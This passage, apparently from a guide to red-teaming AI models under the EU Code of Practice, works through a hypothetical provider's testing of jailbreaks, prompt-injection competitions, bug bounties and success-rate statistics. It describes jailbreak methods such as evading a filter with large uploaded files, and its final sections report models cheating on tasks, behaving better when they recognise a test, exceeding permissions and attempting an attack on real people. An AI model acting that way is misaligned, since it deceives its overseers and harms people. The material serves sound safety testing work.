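*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later competition, in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts to plant hidden instructions for 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The rules were stricter, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and meet criteria for concealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. However, participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker who plants text on a web page normally can't. Attacks that beat the most resistant models often worked on the others too, so a provider can learn from successful attacks on a competitor's model.

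Because anyone can enter these competitions, organisers have to use simulated tools or harmless stand-ins. Osier could run one on hidden instructions in emails, but it couldn't give 2,000 strangers a helpful-only version of Osier 4 and a list of questions about viruses.

### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays for results, so it can attract skilled people who would not take a job with the provider. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. The bounty tested filters that Anthropic had trained on examples generated from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

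About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405 based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and about 183 actively participated. Anthropic explained how the defences were built and gave everyone the same ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed, and try once more.

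Over two months, the red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours and submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid them $95,000. No report answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six, but when the graders required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five.

One reported attack seemed at first to have succeeded completely, but the cause was a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. The classifiers had worked, but a real attacker could have used the same error. This is a good reason to red-team the complete product.

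The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, so it was too strict to release. Its resistance to attack is not evidence that a more permissive filter would be resistant too.

Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

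The different result doesn't prove that the public was better at jailbreaking than the invited group. The demonstration used other questions and graded each answer immediately, whereas bounty participants had one retry. A real criminal would have neither advantage. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although normally it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weakness. Still, a provider that had stopped after the first programme could have reported thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, when one more week of attacks was enough to find one.

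### Testers look for what earns a reward

The software developer Simon Willison criticised Anthropic on his blog for setting a single universal jailbreak as the goal, since a method that answers only some of the questions also reveals a worrying gap. The bounty partly addressed this by paying more when more questions were answered. But his point still matters for any scenario in which two or three answers would be enough. In those scenarios, Osier pays for a single useful answer.

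Rewards can also encourage participants to exploit the scoring system. Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best reports in the bounty had done this, by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by obtaining very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected terms. Answers needed only half the full level of detail to earn payment, so participants also had little reason to look for something better. Osier will therefore pay a first instalment when the automated judge accepts an attack, and the rest after a biologist confirms that the answers are useful.

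The briefing given to attackers can also affect the results. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used human attackers. Some engagements lasted half an hour and others two weeks, and some instructions never explained what would count as harmful. The researchers then adapted five real briefings and gave them to an AI attacker, keeping the attack method the same. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the briefing contained examples and 14.4% when it didn't. The success rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them.

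These figures may not apply to people, and other differences between the five briefings could explain part of the gap. Still, the figures are a good reason to keep the exact instructions with the results. Osier gives half of its red-teamers a broad briefing and the other half detailed examples, then swaps the groups halfway through, so that one document doesn't determine where everybody looks.

### Uneven skill and disputed verdicts

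About 50 of the 324 workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much better than others at getting harmful answers, and some saved time by reusing one sentence with a few words changed, which payment per task encourages. In Anthropic's public demonstration, only four of 339 people passed every level. Headcount is therefore a poor measure of a red team's strength, and losing one exceptional tester could change the result.

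Providers can reduce this problem by setting applicants a trial task, recording each person's results separately and giving the best testers more time. Osier also keeps some places for people with no record in jailbreaking, because a team of only past winners may try the same methods.

Disagreement about whether an attack succeeded is harder to remove. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the attacker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Agreement among the four ratings was only 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. Without the attacker's rating, agreement rose to at most 0.55.

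The question in that study was whether the AI had said "something bad", which leaves a lot of room for opinion. A narrower criterion should help, such as whether the answer contains the information a beginner needs for a particular step. An appeal procedure also helps, as does keeping the original ratings when reviewers disagree. An automated grader doesn't settle every dispute. In Anthropic's demonstration, the grader refused to assess about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question.

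Experts who could settle such disputes are scarce, and a biologist may not be good at jailbreaking. Osier pairs each of its biologists with several experienced red-teamers, who do most of the attacking. The biologist spends a few hours a week explaining which partial answers are worth pursuing and which are nonsense.

### Protecting the testers and the material

Red-teamers may spend weeks reading about violence, abuse or mass killing. The people who check automated attacks face the same material. Feffer and colleagues used no human attackers in their study, but they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

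Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed content moderation and adopted several of their suggestions. The instructions warned workers about what they might see, let them choose topics within their own limits and encouraged breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview and skip conversations, and could talk to one another and to the researchers in a group chat. They earned at least $20 an hour regardless of how much they read. In surveys, their average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and many enjoyed the work. But the surveys were optional and only 15 people answered them, so they don't show what months of more extreme material would do. Microsoft's team also recommends that testers be able to stop when they need to and have access to mental health support.

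Osier briefs its testers in person before they see the model. They learn which version they are attacking, what counts as success, which subjects they may refuse, and who to call if something upsets them. They can leave a task without losing pay or a future contract.

The briefing also covers how to handle material that could help a real attacker. Sharma and colleagues chose questions that didn't themselves reveal dangerous information, and told participants which answers had passed but not their scores. Osier does the same, and its testers work on company computers that block copying and outside email. Only the biologists can open the helpful-only answers used as the grading standard. If Osier 4 gives a dangerous answer, the tester stops, marks the conversation and calls the duty biologist. Testers must not try the procedure, look up the missing steps or paste the answer into another chatbot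 to check whether it is correct.

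## Combining automated and human testing

Neither the AI Act nor the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets a ratio of automated to human testing. Measure 3.2 of the Code requires methods that are appropriate for the model and the risk, and they must include some open-ended testing. Recital (f) adds that a more efficient method deserves recognition if the provider can demonstrate that it makes the model at least as safe. Osier may therefore automate nearly all its testing for one risk and rely mostly on people for another, if it can justify both choices.

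To justify them, it needs evidence about which kind of testing finds more weaknesses. The published comparisons appear to contradict one another.

### Why the comparisons disagree

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. In each of its 30 challenges, users try to get past a language model's defences, for example to make it reveal a secret. They can type their attacks or write a program to send them. Users who automated at least some of their work on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who only typed.

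These rates count a challenge as solved however many attempts it took. Automated sessions averaged about 470 attempts and manual ones eight. Only about 2% of individual attempts succeeded, so the number of attempts probably explains much of the difference. Users also chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be better attackers whichever method they use. Successful manual sessions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but Mulla and colleagues point out that few people would automate a challenge they could solve by hand in minutes.

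People did better in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, typically after testing their defences with stored attacks or generic search programs. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

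They also held an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and an automated search program attempted the same 29 scenarios, which involved hiding instructions in material that an AI agent would read. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them.

That result treats the whole crowd as one attacker. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, but the program had a single run of at most 800 attempts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the program. A provider with two or three testers therefore shouldn't expect the crowd's 100% success rate.

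In July 2026, OpenAI published a comparison that strongly favoured automation. It gave its trained attacker, GPT-Red, scenarios from the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it could not try its attack on the target first, and did much better when it could.

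GPT-Red had also trained against OpenAI's own models, up to GPT-5.5, which no human competitor could do. And the organisers had already decided what each attack should achieve and where the attacker could place it. OpenAI acknowledges that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not. It also says GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations and jailbreaks for forbidden content, which are central to Osier's biology tests.

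In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), training raised an attacker model's success rate from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on others. The attacker was a small model, so a larger one might adapt better to unfamiliar goals.

Together, the studies suggest that programs do best when someone has defined the goal, a computer can check whether the attack worked, and each attempt takes few resources. Attacks that hide instructions for agents meet all three conditions. A provider that tested for these attacks only by hand in late 2026 would struggle to argue that its methods were state of the art. None of the comparisons covers expert-level biology, where checking an answer may take a specialist, so they don't support replacing Osier's biologists with a program.

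### A working sequence

Mulla and colleagues suggest that people look for promising attacks and programs then explore variations on them. Their data don't test this arrangement. Users who combined typing and automation solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who only automated solved 76.9%. But anyone whose first program worked had no reason to try typing, so the combined group probably contains more of the difficult cases.

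A provider can turn the suggestion into a six-step cycle: an automated sweep, human exploration, automated variation, expert judgement, a fix and a retest. Osier's work on Osier 4 shows what each step contributes.

Osier first runs an automated sweep of 40,000 attacks using its 60 biology requests. The filter blocks almost all of them, but 12 get partial answers, and nine of those involve an uploaded spreadsheet. The program passes the transcripts to the human testers, sorted by topic, language and format, because a success rate alone wouldn't show them where to look. Without the sweep, expensive specialists might spend days finding weaknesses that a program could find overnight.

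Two red-teamers and a biologist then spend a week testing the model with spreadsheets. They get answers to seven requests and suspect that the filter checks only part of a large file. They hand over the full conversations, their explanation and a note of which details seemed to matter.

They also spend a third of their time on areas where the sweep found nothing. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, stored attacks never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. If Osier skipped human exploration, it could conclude that its safeguards were strong when its automated tests had only missed the attacks that work.

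*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should complement human judgement, and warns that the push to automate could get in the way of strengthening the workforce behind it. As automated testing improves, a provider may be tempted to keep people only for checking the results. If it stops training people to attack models, it will have nobody to test a model by hand when the automated tests find nothing.

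Next, a program repeats the testers' method with other file types, sizes and languages, and with all 60 requests. It gets answers to 31 requests, and the method works with any large enough file. Without this step, Osier would know of only seven answers and might fix the problem only for spreadsheets.

Programs are well suited to this work because they can keep trying after repeated failures. In one Crucible challenge, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, and Mulla and colleagues think a person would probably have given up after a few dozen.

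Evidence from ordinary computer security is similar. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that an AI agent missed some weaknesses that human professionals had found in a computer network. The researchers retested it on four of these with hints, and it found all four. But when a hint was too general, the agent often reported minor problems and moved on. Osier's testers therefore need to describe their finding precisely.

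The program has now produced thousands of answers, too many for the biologists to read. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) suggests starting with the answers on which automated judges disagree. In one of its experiments, eight automated judges assessed 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. They unanimously rejected 918, unanimously accepted 10 and disagreed on the other 112. An expert who read only those 112, about 11% of the total, would have found 39 of the 48 answers (81%) that people had labelled as successful attacks.

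The other nine successes were among the answers on which all the judges agreed, so Osier's biologists also read a random sample of those answers. They conclude that 22 of the 31 requests got an answer at least 80% as useful as the helpful-only version's. Osier's definition of a universal jailbreak requires 45, but the biologists think this jailbreak would still help a novice too much. They give the engineers a severity rating and the risk scenario that the jailbreak affects. Without this information, the engineers might start with the most common failure, even if it were harmless.

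The engineers then have to fix the cause by changing the filter so that it reads whole files. Blocking all large files would be quicker, but it would make the product worse for everyone. One of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Training the model to refuse the 22 requests in their current wording would also be a poor fix. One defence in the same study was a model trained to resist known kinds of attack. Its developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive search raised that to 96%.

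The law firm Burges Salmon describes repeated testing and repair of the biological safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards with access to helpful-only versions and live signals from the filters, and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its filters.

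### Retesting after a fix

The retest needs both old and new attacks. Osier first repeats the attacks that worked, then reruns its wider collection as a regression test. It also adds attacks that worked on competitors' models. According to *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, between 15% and 50% of the attacks in a large competition also worked on other agents, depending on the model.

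Replaying old attacks can give a misleadingly good result, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show. None of the human attacks from the earlier competition worked when OpenAI replayed them. OpenAI then had GPT-Red write new attacks for the same scenarios, and just under 4% of attempts succeeded. This test left out the product's other safeguards, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

Engineers can also fit a fix too closely to the attacks they have seen. OpenAI reduced this problem by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and keeping the stronger half for testing. It also kept some datasets and all agentic coding out of this training. The model resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these held-back tests, and 89% in the best case. Osier similarly hides a third of its successful variations from the engineers and uses them in the retest.

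Osier then restarts its adaptive attacker from scratch against the repaired filter, and asks two testers who didn't work on the original finding to look for another way to bypass it. It also sends a set of harmless biology questions to check that students can still get answers. If the testers find a new weakness, Osier returns to the variation step. Either way, Osier restarts its 3,000-hour count because of the fix.

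### Dividing a fixed budget

This cycle could continue indefinitely, so Osier needs a way to decide how to spend its remaining money. A useful rule is to spend the next hour of testing where it is most likely to change the release decision, whether that means delaying the launch, restricting access, adding safeguards or cancelling the release. The rule isn't in the Act or the Code, but it follows from the idea that testing should be proportionate to the risk. Decision analysts call the underlying principle the *value of information*.

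For each option, Osier estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

chance of changing the decision = chance of a new finding × chance that such a finding would change the decision

Suppose Osier has €10,000 to allocate. It could pay for 100 hours of a specialist's time or spend the same amount on computation. The probabilities in the table are Osier's own estimates.

| Next €10,000 | Chance of a new finding | Chance that it changes the decision | Product |
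|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or dishonest accounts in the scheme for vetted biologists | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Skilled red-teamers attacking the public biology safeguards | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Better tools for the cyber capability test | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Stored biology attacks in more languages | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Automated jailbreaks of the cyber safeguards | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |

Automated attacks on the cyber safeguards are the most likely to find a weakness, but they come last because Osier based its decision on cyber offence mainly on the model's limited ability. Better tools for the capability test could show that the model is more capable than Osier found.

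Osier therefore spends the first €10,000 on the scheme for biologists. If the testers find nothing, Osier might lower its estimate of the chance of a new finding there from 30% to 10%. The product would then fall to 5%, and the next €10,000 would go to the public biology safeguards.

The same reasoning helps Osier decide when to stop a program. Nasr and colleagues allowed their search 800 attempts per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. They suspect that several parallel searches would make better use of extra attempts than one long search. When its program stops improving, Osier can restart it from a different point or give the problem to a person.

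The rule's obvious weakness is that the probabilities are guesses, so a manager who wants to launch on time could make every further test look pointless. Osier has two people outside the product team write down their estimates before each round and compare them with the results afterwards. It also doesn't let the rule reduce the minimums in its test plan, including the 3,000 hours on biology. It protects the tenth of testers' time reserved for open-ended work too, because nobody can estimate the chance of finding a problem nobody has imagined. If the rule gives two options similar products, Osier chooses the one that concerns the worse harm.

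For Osier 3.1, the minor update, the rule leads to a much smaller, mostly automated test. Osier 3's safety never depended on its refusals, so only an unexpected increase in ability is likely to change the decision. After running the short benchmarks and the 2,000 stored attacks, Osier pays a biologist for one day to try the update, with its refusals removed, on tasks that Osier 3 failed. If the update also fails them, Osier stops testing.

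If 180 of the stored attacks succeed instead of 43, a person should next read the successful conversations to find the cause, because running the attacks again would only confirm the number. A program can then check whether the same weakness affects requests related to the four specified risks, and specialists can assess any answers that look useful to an attacker.

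## What red-team numbers can show

When Osier tested its minor update, Osier 3.1, 43 of the 2,000 stored attacks succeeded, an attack success rate of 2.15%. That figure covers one set of attacks, one version of the model and one judge. Osier wants to know something broader, such as how often real attackers would succeed after release, and estimating that from the test result requires assumptions.

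### The definitions behind a success rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. A success rate estimates a probability. To identify that probability, a reader has to know what counted as an attempt, what counted as a success, who the attackers were, what resources they had, and exactly which target they attacked.

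Suppose Osier makes ten attempts at each of its 60 biology requests and gets 12 useful answers, which cover nine different requests. It could report that 2% of attempts succeeded (12 out of 600) or that 15% of requests got a useful answer (9 out of 60). Both figures are correct, but comparing one company's rate per attempt with another's rate per request would be meaningless.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a study of jailbreaks for Meta's Llama 2, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an established one. The new method collected 392 answers to each harmful request, varying how randomly the model chose its words, and a scoring program picked the answer that looked most harmful. The established method got one answer per request. Even a request with only a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392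 tries.

To test repetition alone, the researchers sent a small Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, without any jailbreak. With settings that made the model's answers very random, 83% of the requests got at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. The other study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The best reached 88% and most stayed below 60%, although that study used a different judge. A tester who reports that an elaborate jailbreak works within 50 tries should therefore also report the result of sending the same request 50 times without it.

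The choice of requests can also distort the rate, because a model gets a worse score for answering harmless ones. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy.

The choice of attacker can matter even more. For example, Perez and colleagues' trained attacker got offensive replies more than ten times as often as their untrained one. A rate measured on the model alone also doesn't apply to a product with filters.

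Red-teamers don't always need to measure a success rate. Finding one universal jailbreak and confirming that it works proves that the weakness exists, however many attempts it took.

### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose Osier makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt affects another, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

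p_upper = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If 300 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, because at any higher rate there would be less than a one-in-twenty chance of 300 straight failures. For other sample sizes, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 3,000 straight failures would give an upper bound of about 0.1%.

A 1% success rate may sound low, but attackers can try again. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is:

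1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.01 and k = 100, this comes to about 63%. Osier's 300 failed attempts therefore don't rule out that most people who try 100 times would succeed. To show with the same confidence that no more than 5% of such people would succeed, Osier would need about 5,840 attempts without a success.

### When attempts depend on one another

Red-team attempts are rarely independent. Osier's 300 attempts might be 30 different prompts sent ten times each. If a prompt that fails once always fails, the repeats add no information, so Osier has only 30 independent results and the upper bound is about 10%.

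Usually the repeats add some information. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of attempts like this:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats per prompt, and ρ measures how similar the results for one prompt are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 300 attempts give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 5%. Osier can't calculate ρ from 300 failed attempts, because all the results are the same. It has to take a value from earlier tests or assume a cautious one.

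The formula for repeated attempts has a related weakness, because some requests are much more likely to get an answer than others. If every request has a 1% chance of getting an answer on each try, about 63% of requests will get one within 100 tries. If one request in a hundred always gets an answer and the rest never do, the average success rate per try is also 1%, but only 1% of requests will get an answer within 100 tries.

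Chouldechova and colleagues saw this effect in their experiments. At most of the settings they tested, a single try succeeded about 20% of the time on average. But when they took 49 answers per request, settings with more randomness produced at least one success on more of the requests. Greater randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it gave a small chance on each try to others that had almost never worked. Osier therefore keeps the results for each request separately, since the average would hide such a change.

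Adaptive attackers cause a bigger problem, because their chance of success on the 200th attempt depends on what they learned from the first 199. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, an upper bound calculated from the stored attacks that failed against GPT-5 Mini would have been reassuringly low but useless against their adaptive search. Once someone posts a working method online, the next person's chance of success can jump from almost zero to almost 100%.

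Osier can partly avoid this by counting each attacker's whole campaign as one attempt. If 20 testers work separately for a week and all fail, the upper bound on the chance that a similar person would succeed in a week is about 14%. That is much higher than the bound from thousands of individual messages, but it is closer to what Osier needs to know. The calculation assumes the campaigns are independent, so the testers can't share ideas during the week.

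### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge misses some successful attacks and flags some harmless answers. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of failures that it correctly leaves alone. If Osier knows both, it can estimate the true success rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

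For example, suppose the judge flags 4% of outputs and has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98:

(0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

Out of 10,000 outputs, about 256 would be real successes, and the judge would flag 205 of them. It would also flag 195 of the 9,744 harmless outputs. Almost half of the 400 flagged outputs would therefore be false alarms, even though the judge classifies 98% of harmless outputs correctly.

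The correction depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are estimated. Suppose Osier's biologists check 500 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged ten. The observed false-alarm rate is 2%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 3.6%. The corrected success rate then ranges from about 3.8% down to 0.5%. When real successes are rare, Osier should spend more of its experts' time checking harmless answers, because small errors in estimating the false-alarm rate have the largest effect.

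Osier also can't assume that the judge makes the same mistakes with every model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two models each succeed half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both but makes different kinds of error, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case, in which two automated judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response as harmful. A provider that compares two versions of its own model should therefore have experts check a sample from each.

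If a provider can't measure how much the judge misses, it can remove as many false alarms as possible and report the number of cases still flagged as a minimum. The AI Security Institute did this when it counted how often models cheated in its evaluations. It revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms, tested it on examples of cheating that people had found, and presented the results as lower bounds.

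### Hours until the first success

The budget for Osier 4's main biology test is in hours, which are often a better measure of an attacker's effort than messages. But some testers will still have found nothing when the test ends.

Suppose Osier divides the 300 hours it planned for its cyber safeguards among ten testers, who each have up to 30 hours to find a jailbreak. Three succeed, after 6, 15 and 27 hours. One falls ill after 20 hours, and the other six use all 30 hours without success.

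The three successful testers took 16 hours on average, but that figure ignores the seven who had not succeeded. If Osier counts those seven as if they had succeeded when they stopped, the average is about 25 hours, which is still too low. Statisticians call such unfinished times *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and often use the *Kaplan–Meier method*. At each success, Osier multiplies the share of testers who have not yet succeeded by the fraction of those still working who did not succeed at that moment:

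- After 6 hours, one of ten testers succeeds: 9/10 = 90% remain.
- After 15 hours, one of nine succeeds: 90% × 8/9 = 80%.
- After 27 hours, one of the seven still working succeeds: 80% × 6/7 ≈ 69%.

Osier can therefore estimate that about 31% of similar testers would find a jailbreak within 30 hours. Because that is fewer than half, it can report only that the median time is more than 30 hours.

This method assumes that testers stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success, such as illness. A tester who quits because the task seems hopeless violates that assumption. The curve also shouldn't be extrapolated past 30 hours, because the best testers tend to succeed early and those who remain may be much slower.

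Suppose the team completes its 3,000 hours of biology testing without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 95% upper bound is about 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, if 2,000 people each spent five hours attacking the model after release, Osier could expect up to ten successes. Similarly, participants in the public demonstration of Anthropic's filters found a universal jailbreak, which participants in the bug bounty had not.

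Hours are more useful for comparing versions of a model, provided the testers' skill and goal stay the same. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the time the Institute's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The red-teamers still found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system they tested.

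### Failures too rare to see in a test

Some failures are too rare for any practical test to measure but will still happen after release, a limit that Anthropic acknowledges in its own audit. If a model fails once in a million conversations, a service that handles 100 million conversations a month would have about 100 failures a month.

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures with extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from a shorter record. For each test query, they estimate how likely the model is to produce the harmful output, even if that chance is tiny. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict how likely the worst queries in a much larger set are to produce it.

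In some of their experiments, the researchers tracked revealing keywords instead of complete harmful answers, because the probability of a complete harmful answer is usually very small. The method could forecast what share of later queries would exceed a chosen probability of producing those keywords, even though every test query was below it.

The forecast depends heavily on the distribution assumed for the extreme values. Jones and colleagues compared their method with one that assumes a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. The log-normal method underestimated the extreme values only moderately, but it greatly underestimated how often the behaviour would occur.

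The test queries must also resemble the ones people will send after release. This is a reasonable assumption when the provider of a customer-service agent has months of records, but a poor one when a jailbreaker is looking for the worst possible query and may use a method that did not exist during the test.

Finally, the forecast requires a good estimate of the probability that each query gets a harmful answer. If a query gets one once in 100,000 tries, a tester would have to send it about 300,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer at least once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of tries needed through *importance sampling*. The researchers steer the model towards the harmful behaviour so that it appears more often, then correct the estimate for the steering.

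### The Code's three tests of rigour

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, all defined in the Code's glossary. Much of this arithmetic helps a signatory meet these requirements.

*Internal validity* means that the results are accurate for the test itself. Too few attempts, an unreliable judge, a wrong assumption of independence or a technical fault can all weaken it. The AI Security Institute once misconfigured a cyber test, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat and even ran code on an outside service. Its failure to complete the task was not evidence of how well it could hack, and repeating the test would not have changed that.

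*Reproducibility* means that someone who uses the same data, methods, code and conditions gets consistent results. Language models are partly random, so a second team should expect a similar success rate rather than identical answers. To check this, it needs to know how the first team counted successes. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the code they release. Unless researchers have logged the individual results, it is often impossible to correct the figures later.

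*External validity* means the results are a good guide to what the model will do outside the test. Osier's results can lack it even if every calculation is right, for example if its testers work only in English but its customers also use other languages. External validity is becoming harder to achieve because many models can now detect when someone is testing them.

### Models that recognise a test

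Evaluators can read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it suspects a test. Monitoring programs also use this reasoning, along with an agent's actions, to catch bad behaviour. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the AI Security Institute warned on 2 December that monitoring is getting harder, based on its pre-release tests of models. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that allow people to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the Institute had expected.

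Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs of evaluation awareness, and its November results for Claude Mythos 5.2 are worrying. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in the company's automated audit scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity, and a transcript scores 6 only if a judge finds that the awareness is connected to a concrete choice, so suspecting a test is not enough. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

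A red-team result can depend on whether the prompt says the task is a test. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat, and it cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it.

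The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws, though it had almost never cheated in most of the tasks designed to tempt it. A provider that tested only with those designed tasks would have underestimated the problem.

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was testing had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. The sentence in peralice's experiment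 also roughly revealed what the test measured, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 so strongly.

Given these findings, a provider can't apply a standard discount for evaluation awareness and has to measure the effect on its own model. Suppose Osier 4 exceeds its permissions in 10 of its 5,000 agent runs, a rate of 0.2%. Osier then finds that the model seemed to recognise the test in 4,500 of those runs, and that it exceeded its permissions in one of them, a rate of 0.02%. In the other 500 runs it did so nine times, a rate of 1.8%. If customers' tasks don't look like tests, 1.8% is probably the better estimate for their use, and a claim that Osier 4 keeps to its permissions becomes much weaker.

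Even that comparison is imperfect, because the 500 runs may have involved harder tasks. It would be better to run the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal the test, or to change the model's awareness of being tested from inside the model. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when evaluation awareness was removed and decreased when it was added.

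Providers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking conversations from a recent product, removing identifying details about users, and having the new model continue from the same starting point. This gives a realistic mix of ordinary requests. The method is less useful for Osier's biology tests, because few of those conversations will involve a skilled attacker seeking help with a weapon.

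Bad behaviour in a test counts as evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a *supply-chain attack* (an attack through software or services that the victims rely on) against real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people.

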